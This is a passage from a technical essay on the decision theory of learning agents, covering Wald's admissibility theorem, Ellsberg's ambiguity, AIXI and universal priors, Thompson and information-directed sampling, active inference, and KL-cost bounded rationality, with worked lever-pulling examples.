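The statistician Abraham Wald needed neither bets nor a full set of preferences. His argument, which he published in its full form in 1950, uses only the loss that each policy would have on each task. Consider two tasks and three policies:

| Policy | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Expected loss if task 1 has probability 0.5 | Expected loss if task 1 has probability 0.7 |
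|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose A or B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The coin toss has a lower expected loss than C on both tasks. A policy *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one, so the coin toss dominates C. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy dominates it.

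We can see how priors come in by plotting each policy as a point, with its loss on task 1 along the horizontal axis and its loss on task 2 along the vertical axis. Mixing A and B in different proportions gives every point on the line between (1, 4) and (4, 1). Mixing all three policies fills in the triangle between them. The admissible policies are the points on the edge from A to B, opposite C, where the agent cannot reduce one loss without increasing the other.

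If task 1 has probability p, a policy's expected loss is p times its loss on task 1 plus (1 − p) times its loss on task 2. Policies with equal expected loss therefore lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. The best policies for a given prior are the last points of the triangle that a line with that slope touches as it moves towards the lower left. When p = 0.5, these are all the points on the edge from A to B. A higher p makes the line steeper, so it last touches only A, while a lower p makes it last touch only B. The line never touches C last, so C is not the best policy for any prior.

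Wald's theorem works in the other direction, from policies to priors. Mixing policies makes the set of achievable losses convex, so for any admissible policy, a straight line passes through the point representing its losses with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a prior for which the policy is optimal. With more than two tasks, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

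According to Polson and Zantedeschi's *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior if there are finitely many tasks, all losses are finite, the agent can randomise, and the set of rules is compact. Compactness ensures that if a sequence of rules keeps improving, some available rule matches its limit. With infinitely many tasks, the theorem needs further regularity conditions and shows only that an admissible rule is either Bayes-optimal or a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

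Randomisation matters here because, without the coin toss, C would be admissible but not optimal for any prior. Neither A nor B alone dominates C, since C is better than A on task 2 and better than B on task 1.

Conversely, with finitely many tasks, a Bayes-optimal policy is always admissible if the prior gives every task a positive probability. Without that condition, it may not be. An agent certain that it faces task 1 would have no reason to prefer A to a policy with losses of 1 and 9, although A dominates that policy.

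In the preface to the later edition, Savage writes that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he concedes that he does not mean this with mathematical finality. Wald's theorem gives this view some support because, under its conditions, an agent that avoids dominated policies behaves as if it had a prior, even if it refuses to name one.

Admissibility is a very weak requirement, however. A policy of pulling left a hundred times, whatever happens, is admissible, because any policy that sometimes pulls right does worse on some task where left is better. Always pulling left is optimal for an agent that was certain from the start that left was better, and the theorem doesn't rule out that prior. An admissible policy can also be optimal for more than one prior. If C's losses were 2 and 2, it would be optimal for every prior that gives task 1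 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the agent works internally. The agent could be a lookup table or a program that computes a posterior. Inferring an internal model from good performance requires different theorems with stronger assumptions.

### Three standards that do not coincide

It is tempting to treat these arguments as three routes to the same agent. Polson and Zantedeschi show why that is a mistake by separating three properties a forecaster might have:

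- *Admissibility*: for each amount of data, no other rule dominates the forecaster's rule.
- *Coherence under one prior*: every forecast is the posterior predictive from the same prior.
- *Self-consistency*: by the forecaster's own probabilities, its next forecast will on average equal its current one. This is the *martingale property*.

A forecaster can be self-consistent and still have an infinite expected loss. One example is a forecaster that sets the probability of heads to the proportion of heads so far. After seven heads in ten tosses, it forecasts 0.7. It is self-consistent because, by its own estimate, the proportion has a 70% chance of rising to 8/11 and a 30% chance of falling to 7/11, which gives an expected proportion of exactly 0.7. But if the first three tosses are heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, and a tail on the next toss would mean an infinite log loss. Any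 coin that can land either way has some chance of producing this sequence, so the expected loss is infinite for every such coin. Adding half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the counts keeps the loss finite, and the resulting rule dominates the original. Polson and Zantedeschi note that the failure depends on log loss having no upper limit.

Admissibility does not imply coherence under one prior either. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of heads by adding imaginary tosses to its counts, half a head and half a tail after an odd number of real tosses, and one of each after an even number. Each forecast is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and so admissible on its own, but the prior keeps changing. After one head the forecast is 0.75. A second head would leave it at 0.75 and a tail would reduce it to 0.5, so the forecaster expects its next forecast to average about 0.69,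 whereas under a single prior it would expect 0.75.

Coherence under one prior implies self-consistency, and also admissibility if the prior covers all the tasks and the loss varies smoothly enough. But the martingale property holds only on average over the tasks in the prior. If a coin's true bias is 0.9, the forecasts of a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 will probably rise, even though the Bayesian is coherent. A test of the property therefore has to average over tasks or use the forecaster's own predictions to generate the data. A forecaster that passes may still be a poor one, like the one that gave tails a probability of zero.

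### Ambiguity

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single prior can explain. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100:

| Bet | Wins on | Expected payout in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $33 |
| 2 | Black | $0 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | $33 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | $67 |

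Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies the opposite. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 both lose if the ball is yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both win, so yellow should not affect either choice. If yellow is ignored, both choices are between red and black, so someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

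Ellsberg called the feature of the urn that produces this pattern *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty to which the agent can attach no single well-founded probability. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes one rule for dealing with it, *maxmin expected utility*. The agent keeps a set of priors, evaluates each option using whichever prior makes it look worst, and chooses the option with the highest value. If the set contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the rule gives the values in the table and the popular choice in each pair. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to avoid ambiguity. In their account, data can reduce ambiguity because the priors in the set become more alike as the agent learns.

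A Bayesian can reply that the unknown proportions are one more thing to be uncertain about. If black and yellow are interchangeable in the prior, black has a probability of 1/3 and the agent should be indifferent between the two bets in each pair. On this view the popular choices are mistakes, and people should correct them once they see the conflict. But Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after reconsidering them in light of the postulates.

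A more serious objection to maxmin is that it makes an agent *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that the agent abandons its own plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between bets 3 and 4. In advance, it plans to take bet 4. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, depending on the mix, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent switches to bet 3. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay the same. The agent can foresee all this, and by its own valuation it should pay up to $33 not to hear the news. Good's theorem rules out such a payment for a Bayesian.

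One defence is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. This keeps the better worst case, but the agent must later make a choice that is no longer best under its rule. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin is consistent if the set of priors includes every combination of a possible belief about what the agent will hear with a possible belief about what the news would mean. In the urn, the set would then have to include priors that give red a probability other than 1/3, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. With those priors added, the agent prefers bet 3 from the start, so it no longer makes the choice that the rule was meant to explain.

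*Minimax regret* is a less pessimistic rule, under which the agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the two-pull problem with a left lever that pays 0.4, maxmin, like minimax, never tries the right lever, but minimax regret does. Staying left could lead to a regret of 1.2 successes, if right always pays, whereas trying right and returning to left after a failure leads to a regret of at most 0.4. Yet this rule can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. If the agent reapplies the rule to the last pull after a failure, the possible regret is almost 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The agent therefore pulls right again, which raises the worst regret over both pulls to 0.8.

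Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose option f earns 8 on one task and 0 on another, while g earns 2 and 4. The largest regret is 4 for f and 6 for g, so the agent chooses f. If option h, which earns 1 and 7, becomes available, the largest regrets of f, g and h become 7, 6 and 7. The agent then switches to g, although h is no better than f by this rule. Savage notes the objection that minimax rules don't give a simple ordering of the options, and by 1971 he considered the rules ill-founded.

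The urn example is therefore a reason to distrust a single prior, but the main alternatives have drawbacks too. The Bayesian argument is strongest for an agent that wants to plan ahead and follow its plan, and weaker for one that would accept some inconsistency to get a better worst-case outcome.

### When none of the candidate tasks is right

An agent that considers only two possible success rates, 0.25 and 0.75, can become almost certain of one even when both are wrong, as happened earlier with the fair coin. If a lever's true rate is 0.6, a hundred pulls will give about 20 more successes than failures, and an agent that started with even odds will typically end up with odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favor of 0.75.

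Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The log odds between two candidates are a sum with one term per observation, and over a long run the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. Here the divergence from the truth is 0.08 bits for the rate of 0.75 and 0.40 bits for 0.25, so the odds in favor of 0.75 double about every three pulls.

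The candidate that forecasts best can still lead to poor actions. If the agent knows that another lever succeeds 70% of the time, it will end up preferring the one it believes succeeds 75% of the time, and will get 0.1 fewer successes per pull on average for as long as it continues. It would observe a success rate of about 60%, but none of its candidates matches that rate. A simple rule that compared the observed rate with 70% would do better. An agent's actions also determine what it observes, so the false task it settles on may depend on its policy.

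Bayesians have a good reply for forecasting. The probability that the agent assigns to any sequence of results is at least each candidate's prior probability times the probability that candidate assigns to the sequence. So with two candidates of equal prior probability, the agent's total log loss exceeds the better candidate's by at most 1 bit, even if both candidates are false. There is no comparable guarantee for reward. The usual remedy is to add more candidates, and the most ambitious version adds every environment a computer could simulate.

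### Where the prior comes from

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. It assigns a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to each program of ℓ bits that could run on a universal computer, a machine able to simulate any other computer. The prior probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. Shorter programs have more weight, so a long run of alternating heads and tails, which a short program can print, gets far more probability than a typical irregular sequence of the same length.

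If a computable process generates the data, the expected extra log loss, summed over an infinite sequence, is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can imitate another by using a translation program, so if that program is 1,000 bits long, switching computers adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total loss, however much data the forecaster sees.

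AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea to an agent that acts. It forecasts observations and rewards by averaging over all computable environments ν:

ξ(observations, rewards | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(observations, rewards | actions),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, assuming that it will continue to choose optimally. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that leaves out no computable environment.

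Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice of universal computer can affect AIXI's behaviour indefinitely. For any computable policy, however foolish, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold. This prior gives a large weight to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI therefore has no reason to depart from the policy, and it never sees the evidence that would refute the prior.

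The lever example shows how this can happen without an extreme prior. The left lever gives a reward of 0.55 per pull, and the agent's discount factor is 0.95, so always pulling left is worth 11. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the first pull on the right lever would break the machine, with no reward then or later. Otherwise, the right lever gives a reward every time, which would be worth 20. Pulling right therefore has an expected value of 10, so the agent always pulls left, even if the right lever is safe.

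The agent at the levers has a prior that prevents it from collecting the data that would correct it. A common reply to worries about the prior therefore fails for this agent. The reply is that two people who watch the same coin usually come to agree, if their priors cover the same biases. Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is undominated in the class of all computable environments, so we cannot use Wald's criterion to distinguish a good universal prior from a bad one.

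An agent can escape a bad prior of this kind by exploring more than the prior recommends. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that, in a very broad class of environments, the expected future reward of an agent using a form of Thompson sampling approaches that of the best policy from the agent's current position. But exploration may already have put the agent in a bad position. If pulling the right lever does break the machine, even the best policy from then on earns nothing, and the agent would have been correct to leave that lever alone.

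## Information as something to gain and as something that costs

An agent that explores more than its prior recommends needs a way to decide how much exploring is enough. Information theory can help by measuring both what the agent gains from an observation and how much effort it puts into working out what to do. Both measures use the KL divergence. The gain is how far the agent's new beliefs diverge from its old ones, and the cost is how far its chosen behaviour diverges from its default behaviour.

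### Learning about the task and learning what to do

Lindley's information gain provides a simple rule for choosing experiments. For each experiment a with possible results y, the agent calculates

IG(a) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | a) H(θ | y, a)

and then runs the experiment with the highest value. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a problem in which this rule works very well. An agent can spread one unit of effort evenly over any subset of 64 options, only one of which is productive. Its reward is the share of the effort that went to the productive option. Testing a single option provides 0.12 bits of information on average, because the test will almost certainly fail. Testing half of the options provides 1 bit, whatever the result, so six rounds of halving are enough to find the productive one. Testing options one at a time can take more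 than sixty rounds. On the first round, both methods have the same expected reward of 1/64, so the faster method costs nothing extra.

The rule can also lead an agent to learn things it has no use for. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can show a customer any selection from its catalogue, and the customer picks the product they like best from it. The shop's reward is 1 if that product is the customer's favourite in the whole catalogue, 1/2 if it is their second choice, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. The shop should always show the whole catalogue, whatever the customer's preferences are.

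Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 products and the shop scores each selection by its expected reward plus 0.1 times the information it would provide about the customer's ranking, measured in *nats* (about 1.44 bits each). Showing everything once reveals the favourite. Showing everything again would score 1, all of it from the reward, because the shop would learn nothing new. Hiding the favourite would score 0.5 for the reward and 0.69 for the information about which product comes second, or 1.19 in total, so the shop hides the product the customer most wants.

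A Bayes-optimal agent would not do this. It values an observation only if some result would change what it does later, and no result would change the shop's best selection. The agent has to consider its whole plan, though, not just its next choice. Suppose one lever succeeds half the time, while another succeeds 75% of the time with probability 0.2 and 25% of the time otherwise. The uncertain lever's predicted chance of success is 0.35. One success would raise it only to 0.46, so a single pull cannot change which lever looks better. Two successes in a row would raise it to 0.60, which would make the uncertain lever look better.

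Russo and Van Roy use a problem of this kind to criticise the *knowledge gradient*, a rule that values an observation by how much it would improve the next decision. With these numbers, the rule assigns no informational value to trying the uncertain lever, so the agent never tries it. Over 1,000 pulls, its expected regret is 50. A Bayes-optimal agent with that many pulls left would try the uncertain lever, because it considers what several results together could show.

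### How learning limits regret

Russo and Van Roy avoid the shop's mistake by measuring information about the best action instead of information about the whole task. If A\* stands for the action that is best on the true task, the shop knows A\* from the start and has nothing to learn about it. In an earlier paper, Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, used the same quantity to limit how much reward an agent can lose. They define the *information ratio* of a pull as

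Γ = (expected regret of the pull)² / (expected information gain about A\* from the pull).

If the ratio is low, the agent can expect to lose a lot of reward only on pulls that also teach it a lot about A\*. This cannot go on for long, because the agent cannot learn more about A\* than it was uncertain about at the start. The proof has three steps:

1. By the definition of Γ, the expected regret of a pull is the square root of Γ times the information gain.
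2. For a given total, a sum of T square roots is largest when the T quantities are equal. If Γ never exceeds a certain value, total expected regret is therefore at most the square root of that value times T times the total information gain.
3. The total expected information gain cannot exceed H, the entropy of the agent's prior probabilities for which action is best.

Together, these steps give

expected regret ≤ √(Γ H T).

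The bound is useful only if we can limit Γ. Russo and Van Roy prove that for Thompson sampling, Γ is at most half the number of actions when rewards lie within a range of 1 and information is measured in nats. Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, so its expected regret is large only if learning that an action is best would greatly raise that action's expected reward. The action's rewards must then depend strongly on whether it is the best one, so taking it is informative.

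If ten levers are equally likely to be best, H is ln 10, or about 2.30, and Γ is at most 5. Over 1,000 pulls, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is therefore at most √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107. Under uniform priors, an agent that pulled levers at random would have an expected regret of about 409.

The bound falls if the agent knows more at the start. If one lever has a 91% chance of being best and the other nine have 1% each, H is 0.50 and the bound is 50. The bound also falls if each pull reveals more. If every pull also showed the rewards the other nine levers would have given, Γ would be at most 1/2 and the original bound would drop from 107 to 34.

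Expected regret here is an average over the prior, so regret on a particular task may exceed the bound. The bound is also useless for very short runs. With ten equally promising levers, it is higher than the largest possible regret for the first eleven pulls. It also does not show how close Thompson sampling comes to the Bayes-optimal policy, because any bound of this kind applies to that policy too, which has the lowest expected regret of any policy.

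### Choosing the pulls that teach the most

Thompson sampling can have much higher regret than necessary, because it only takes actions that might be best. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with an action that is never best but reveals which action is. Suppose exactly one of ten levers gives a reward of 1 every time and the others give nothing. An eleventh lever gives 1/2 if the first lever is the good one, 1/4 if the second is, 1/6 if the third is, and so on down to 1/20. A single pull of the eleventh lever identifies the good one.

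Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh lever, because in every possible task another lever gives a higher reward. It tries the other ten one at a time and fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the good one. An agent that starts with the eleventh lever has an expected regret of 0.85. With a hundred ordinary levers, the figures would be 49.5 and 0.97. The Bayes-optimal policy also starts with the revealing lever. Even an agent that considered only the next pull would choose it, because its expected reward is 0.146 and that of each ordinary lever is 0.1.

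*Information-directed sampling*, the method that Russo and Van Roy propose, minimises the information ratio directly. Before each pull, the agent considers every way of assigning probabilities to its actions and picks the one with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / (expected information gain about A\*).

In the example with ten ordinary levers, the ratio is 2.49 for Thompson sampling and 0.32 for the revealing lever, so the agent pulls the revealing lever. The new method's information ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, so the guarantees for Thompson sampling also apply to the new method. Russo and Van Roy also found that it had lower regret than Thompson sampling in simulations of standard bandit problems, where Thompson sampling was already known to do well.

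Information-directed sampling often randomises. In the earlier example, where an uncertain lever has a 20% chance of being better than a lever that pays half the time, it pulls the uncertain lever a third of the time, while Thompson sampling pulls it 20% of the time. With many pulls left, the Bayes-optimal policy would try the uncertain lever at once, because the agent learns nothing from pulling the other lever and would have fewer pulls left to use what it later learns from the uncertain one. On the last pull, it would never choose the uncertain lever.

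Information-directed sampling does not account for the number of remaining pulls, so it cannot make this switch. Russo and Van Roy show why a rule with this limitation needs randomness. Suppose an agent follows a deterministic rule that depends only on its beliefs. If the agent ever pulls the familiar lever, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it pulls that lever forever. If it never does, it keeps pulling the uncertain lever even after a long run of failures.

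Russo and Van Roy present the method as a substitute for a planning problem that is too hard to solve. It replaces a search over many future pulls with a calculation about the next one. That calculation can also be difficult, because there is no general way to compute the information gain efficiently.

### Expected free energy

*Active inference*, a framework that began in neuroscience, makes information gain part of the agent's objective. Its supporters derive it from the *free energy principle*, which treats an organism's perception and behaviour as ways of improving the fit between the organism's model of the world and what it senses. An active inference agent doesn't have a reward function. Its goals are a probability distribution p over observations, in which the observations it prefers have higher probabilities. For each plan π, the agent calculates the *expected free energy*,

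G(π) = −E[ D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln p(o) ],

where s is the hidden state, o is the observation, q stands for the agent's own beliefs and forecasts, and both averages are over the observations it expects under the plan. The first term is minus the expected information gain about the hidden state. The second is lower when the agent expects observations that it prefers. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is to add up G over the steps of each plan and follow the plan with the lowest total.

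Supporters see this sum as a more general principle than expected utility. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), an agent without preferences would maximise Lindley's information gain, and an agent that ignored information gain would maximise expected utility. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) labels the utility term "Bayes optimal decisions" and the information term "Bayes optimal design". On this view, curiosity and the pursuit of goals come from the same quantity, so curiosity does not need a separate bonus.

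But adding the two terms can lead to a choice that a Bayes-optimal agent would reject. Suppose the agent has one pull remaining. The left lever is known to succeed 55% of the time, and the right lever has a uniform prior. The agent's preferred distribution gives success a probability of 0.8. Pulling left provides no information and has a G of 0.85. Pulling right has a preference term of 0.92, minus 0.19 nats of expected information, for a G of 0.72. The agent pulls right because it has the lower G, although it expects fewer successes and will never use what it learns. It would pull left only if its preferred distribution gave success a probability above about 98%. The strength of the agent's preferences determines how much reward it will give up for each unit of information, whereas for a Bayes-optimal agent this depends on how it can use the information later.

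Expected free energy can also conflict with expected utility when the agent has nothing to discover. If the agent sees the state directly, G reduces to the KL divergence between its predicted and preferred distributions over outcomes. Suppose again that the preferred distribution gives success a probability of 0.8. An action that succeeds 80% of the time matches this distribution, so its G is zero, while an action that always succeeds has a G of 0.22. The agent therefore prefers the action that fails one time in five, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility and values success above failure would choose the action that always succeeds.

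One reply is that sharp enough preferences remove the conflict. As the preferred distribution concentrates on the best outcome, matching it becomes the same as getting that outcome as often as possible. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, in this limit, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, if the agent knows how its actions change the state. But a fixed sequence cannot respond to what the agent observes. In the two-pull problem, the best fixed sequence is to pull left twice, which earns 1.10, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.108 by letting the second pull depend on the first result. The same paper predicts that *sophisticated inference*, in which the agent also plans around the beliefs it would hold after future observations, will do much better than the standard version on most tasks of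 this kind.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes a more modest case. The Bayes-optimal policy already balances exploration against reward, and the paper treats expected free energy as an approximation to that policy. A planner that doesn't work out how it would use new information can compensate by adding a term for information gain. On this account, the term needs no separate justification, but it is useful only where the approximation is good, and in the example with one pull left the approximation is poor.

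Supporters can also deny that an agent aims to maximise anything like utility. A living thing has to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a range, so a preferred distribution may describe its aims better than a scale on which more is always better. That still leaves the question of whether expected free energy follows from the free energy principle itself, and Gottwald and Braun (2020) argue in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that it does not.

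Gottwald and Braun's argument concerns *variational free energy*, which measures how far a trial set of beliefs is from a reference function. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the reference is the agent's model combined with what it has observed. The reference stays fixed while the agent adjusts its beliefs, and the beliefs with the lowest free energy are the posterior. To choose actions by the same method, the agent must also build its preferences into the reference. The most popular way is to give actions with a low expected free energy a higher prior probability. But expected free energy depends on the agent's trial beliefs, so adjusting the beliefs also changes the reference. Gottwald and Braun report that, in practice, perception and action minimise different quantities.

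A second proposal multiplies the preferred distribution directly into the agent's model, which makes it a case of *control as inference*, a method from machine learning. Such an agent assumes that it will succeed and works out which actions would make success likely. Gottwald and Braun conclude that the theory's basic principles do not determine how to combine preferences with the model. In their simulations of simple grid worlds, the proposals also produced very different behavior. Expected free energy therefore seems to be one possible rule for exploration, which has to be judged by how well it performs.

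### When deliberation has a cost

The theories so far assume that an agent can compare all of its options for free. But an antelope that worked out the best escape route from a predator would be caught before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this example to introduce a theory in which choosing well has a price. Before it deliberates, the agent has a default policy p₀, which gives each action a the probability p₀(a). Deliberation changes this into a new policy p, and the agent's objective is to maximise

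Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) ).

The first term is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the default, divided by β, which represents the agent's resources. The higher β is, the less the agent pays for each unit of information. The best policy is

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and the value of the objective is then (1/β) log Z. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and exp(βU(a)) in place of the probability of the data.

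Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, the default chooses each half the time, and β is 1. The agent then chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. Its expected utility is also 0.731, and subtracting the deliberation penalty of 0.111 gives an objective of 0.620. Sticking with the default would give 0.5. Always choosing the better action would give only 0.307, because the penalty would rise to 0.693.

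| β | Probability of the better action | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.137 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| Close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.863 |

The agent comes closer to always taking the best action as β grows, and follows its default as β shrinks to zero, because the effort of deliberating then outweighs the benefit. Negative values of β are useful for modelling surroundings that work against the agent.

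Ortega and Braun derive the KL cost from assumptions about how an agent narrows down its options. The cost of each step depends only on how probable the remaining options were before the step, and it rises as that probability falls. The total cost must also be the same whether the agent takes one step or several, so going from 64 options to 8 and then to 1 costs as much as going straight from 64 to 1. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, and extending it from sets of options to probabilities gives the KL divergence.

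The objective weighs utility against the cost of thinking. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that if the agent did this weighing itself, the weighing would also have a cost, which the agent would have to weigh too, and so on without end. They avoid this regress by having the agent search until it stops, without ever calculating the objective, which describes the result as an outside observer would.

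They give a procedure that produces exactly the right probabilities. The agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It chooses the better action 73.1% of the time and needs 1.5 draws on average.

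The number of draws depends only on how common the good options are, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. According to the formulas, an agent with β = 10 examines about 19 policies on average and gets a utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a random choice. With β = 100, it examines about 200 and gets 0.99.

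Ortega and Braun connect this result to *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. In one example, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. The balls run from 1 to 10, mostly near 5, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, when another draw is expected to raise the highest number by less than 0.02.

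Ortega and Braun extend the theory to a series of choices with the same backward calculation as dynamic programming, using a separate β for each action and each observation. If β is infinite for actions and zero for observations, the calculation becomes Bellman's equation. If the agent also predicts observations with its posterior predictive distribution, the resulting policy is Bayes-optimal.

An agent with limited resources may explore less than the Bayes-optimal policy. In the two-pull problem with a left lever that pays 0.55, the Bayes-optimal policy always starts with the right lever. If the default chooses each lever half the time, an agent with β = 100 starts with the right lever 70% of the time, but an agent with β = 10 does so only 45% of the time. When the agent with β = 10 pulls right first and succeeds, it still switches to the left lever nearly a quarter of the time, so the information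 from the first pull is worth less to it.

### Risk and robustness

When β applies to an observation instead of an action, it describes how much the agent trusts its forecast. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. With β = 0, the agent values a pull at the expected reward of 0.5. With β = −1, it values the pull at 0.380, as in the table, so it would prefer a guaranteed 0.4. For small β, this value is approximately the average reward plus β/2 times the variance, so the agent avoids risk when β is negative and seeks it when β is positive.

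We can also interpret the same number by imagining an opponent who can change the probabilities but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. With β = −1, the opponent would cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.269, which lowers the expected reward to 0.269, with a penalty of 0.111. The expected reward and the penalty add up to 0.380. As β becomes more negative, the penalty for a given change shrinks, until the agent plans for the worst possible outcome, as in minimax. Engineers use related methods, called *robust control*, for machines whose behaviour they cannot model exactly.

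Ortega and Braun suggest that this explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn. An agent can treat the draw of a ball as usual but apply a negative β to the unknown mix of black and yellow. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of drawing black is 1/3 on average but varies with the mix, so the agent prefers to bet on red. For the same reason, it prefers "black or yellow", which has a chance of exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow". Unlike the maxmin rule, this approach allows any degree of caution between trusting the average and assuming the worst. Like maxmin, it departs from the Bayes-optimal policy because the agent does not simply average over its uncertainty about the mix.

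### Learning only what is good enough

In the bounds on Thompson sampling, H is the information needed to identify the best action. An agent that accepts a small loss can often make do with much less. *Rate–distortion theory*, which Shannon developed to study how far a message can be compressed, provides a way to calculate how much less. For an agent, the "rate" is the information that its action has to carry about the task, and the "distortion" is its regret. The least information needed to keep expected regret at or below D is

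R(D) = min I(θ; A), over all policies with expected regret of at most D,

where I(θ; A) is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing the task would reduce uncertainty about the action.

Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing correctly every time requires 1 bit of information. Choosing correctly 90% of the time requires only 0.53 bits, and 75% requires 0.19. Going from 90% to 100% takes 0.47 bits, nearly half the total.

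This is closely related to Ortega and Braun's objective. If the agent's default is its average behaviour over all tasks, its average KL divergence from that default equals the mutual information between task and action. Gottwald and Braun compare the resulting trade-off to Shannon's curve, which separates the combinations of utility and information that some agent could achieve from those that none could. Economists use a similar trade-off in the theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims set out in a 2003 paper. The theory assumes that people have limited attention, so even if they could look up every price or interest rate, they closely follow only what matters most to their decisions.

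The idea matters most when an agent has many options and little time. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls and 1,000 levers with uniform priors. Identifying the best lever would take about 10 bits of information. Identifying one of the best hundred would take 3.3 bits, and its reward would average only about 0.05 less per pull.

Thompson sampling does badly here because it keeps looking for the best lever. With so many untried levers, one will almost always have a very high sampled rate, so the agent spends about 95 of its 100 pulls on levers it has never tried. It can expect about 51 successes, barely more than from choosing at random. An agent that stays with each lever until it fails, then moves to a new one, can expect about 78. The Bayes-optimal policy must do at least this well, so it also settles for a good lever without looking for the best. The horizon and the prior determine when it stops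 searching, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

### Is the KL divergence the right cost?

The KL divergence may not be a good measure of the effort an agent spends computing its choices. Gottwald and Braun note that it depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the steps in between. Finding one name among 1,024 takes about 512 checks on average if the agent reads through the list, but only about 10 if the list is in alphabetical order and the agent repeatedly halves it. Both methods remove the same 10 bits of uncertainty. A single number also cannot show how an agent should balance several resources, such as time, memory and energy.

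Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from a weaker assumption. They treat deliberation as a series of small steps, each moving some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and require only that every step has a cost. Many cost functions meet this requirement, and they can rank the same distributions differently. For example, suppose one agent gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. If both started from equal probabilities, the KL divergence assigns the second a higher cost because it has almost ruled out one option. A cost based on the probability of the leading option would be higher for the first. The requirement allows either ranking because no series of these steps leads from one distribution to the other, even if the agent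 can also relabel the options.

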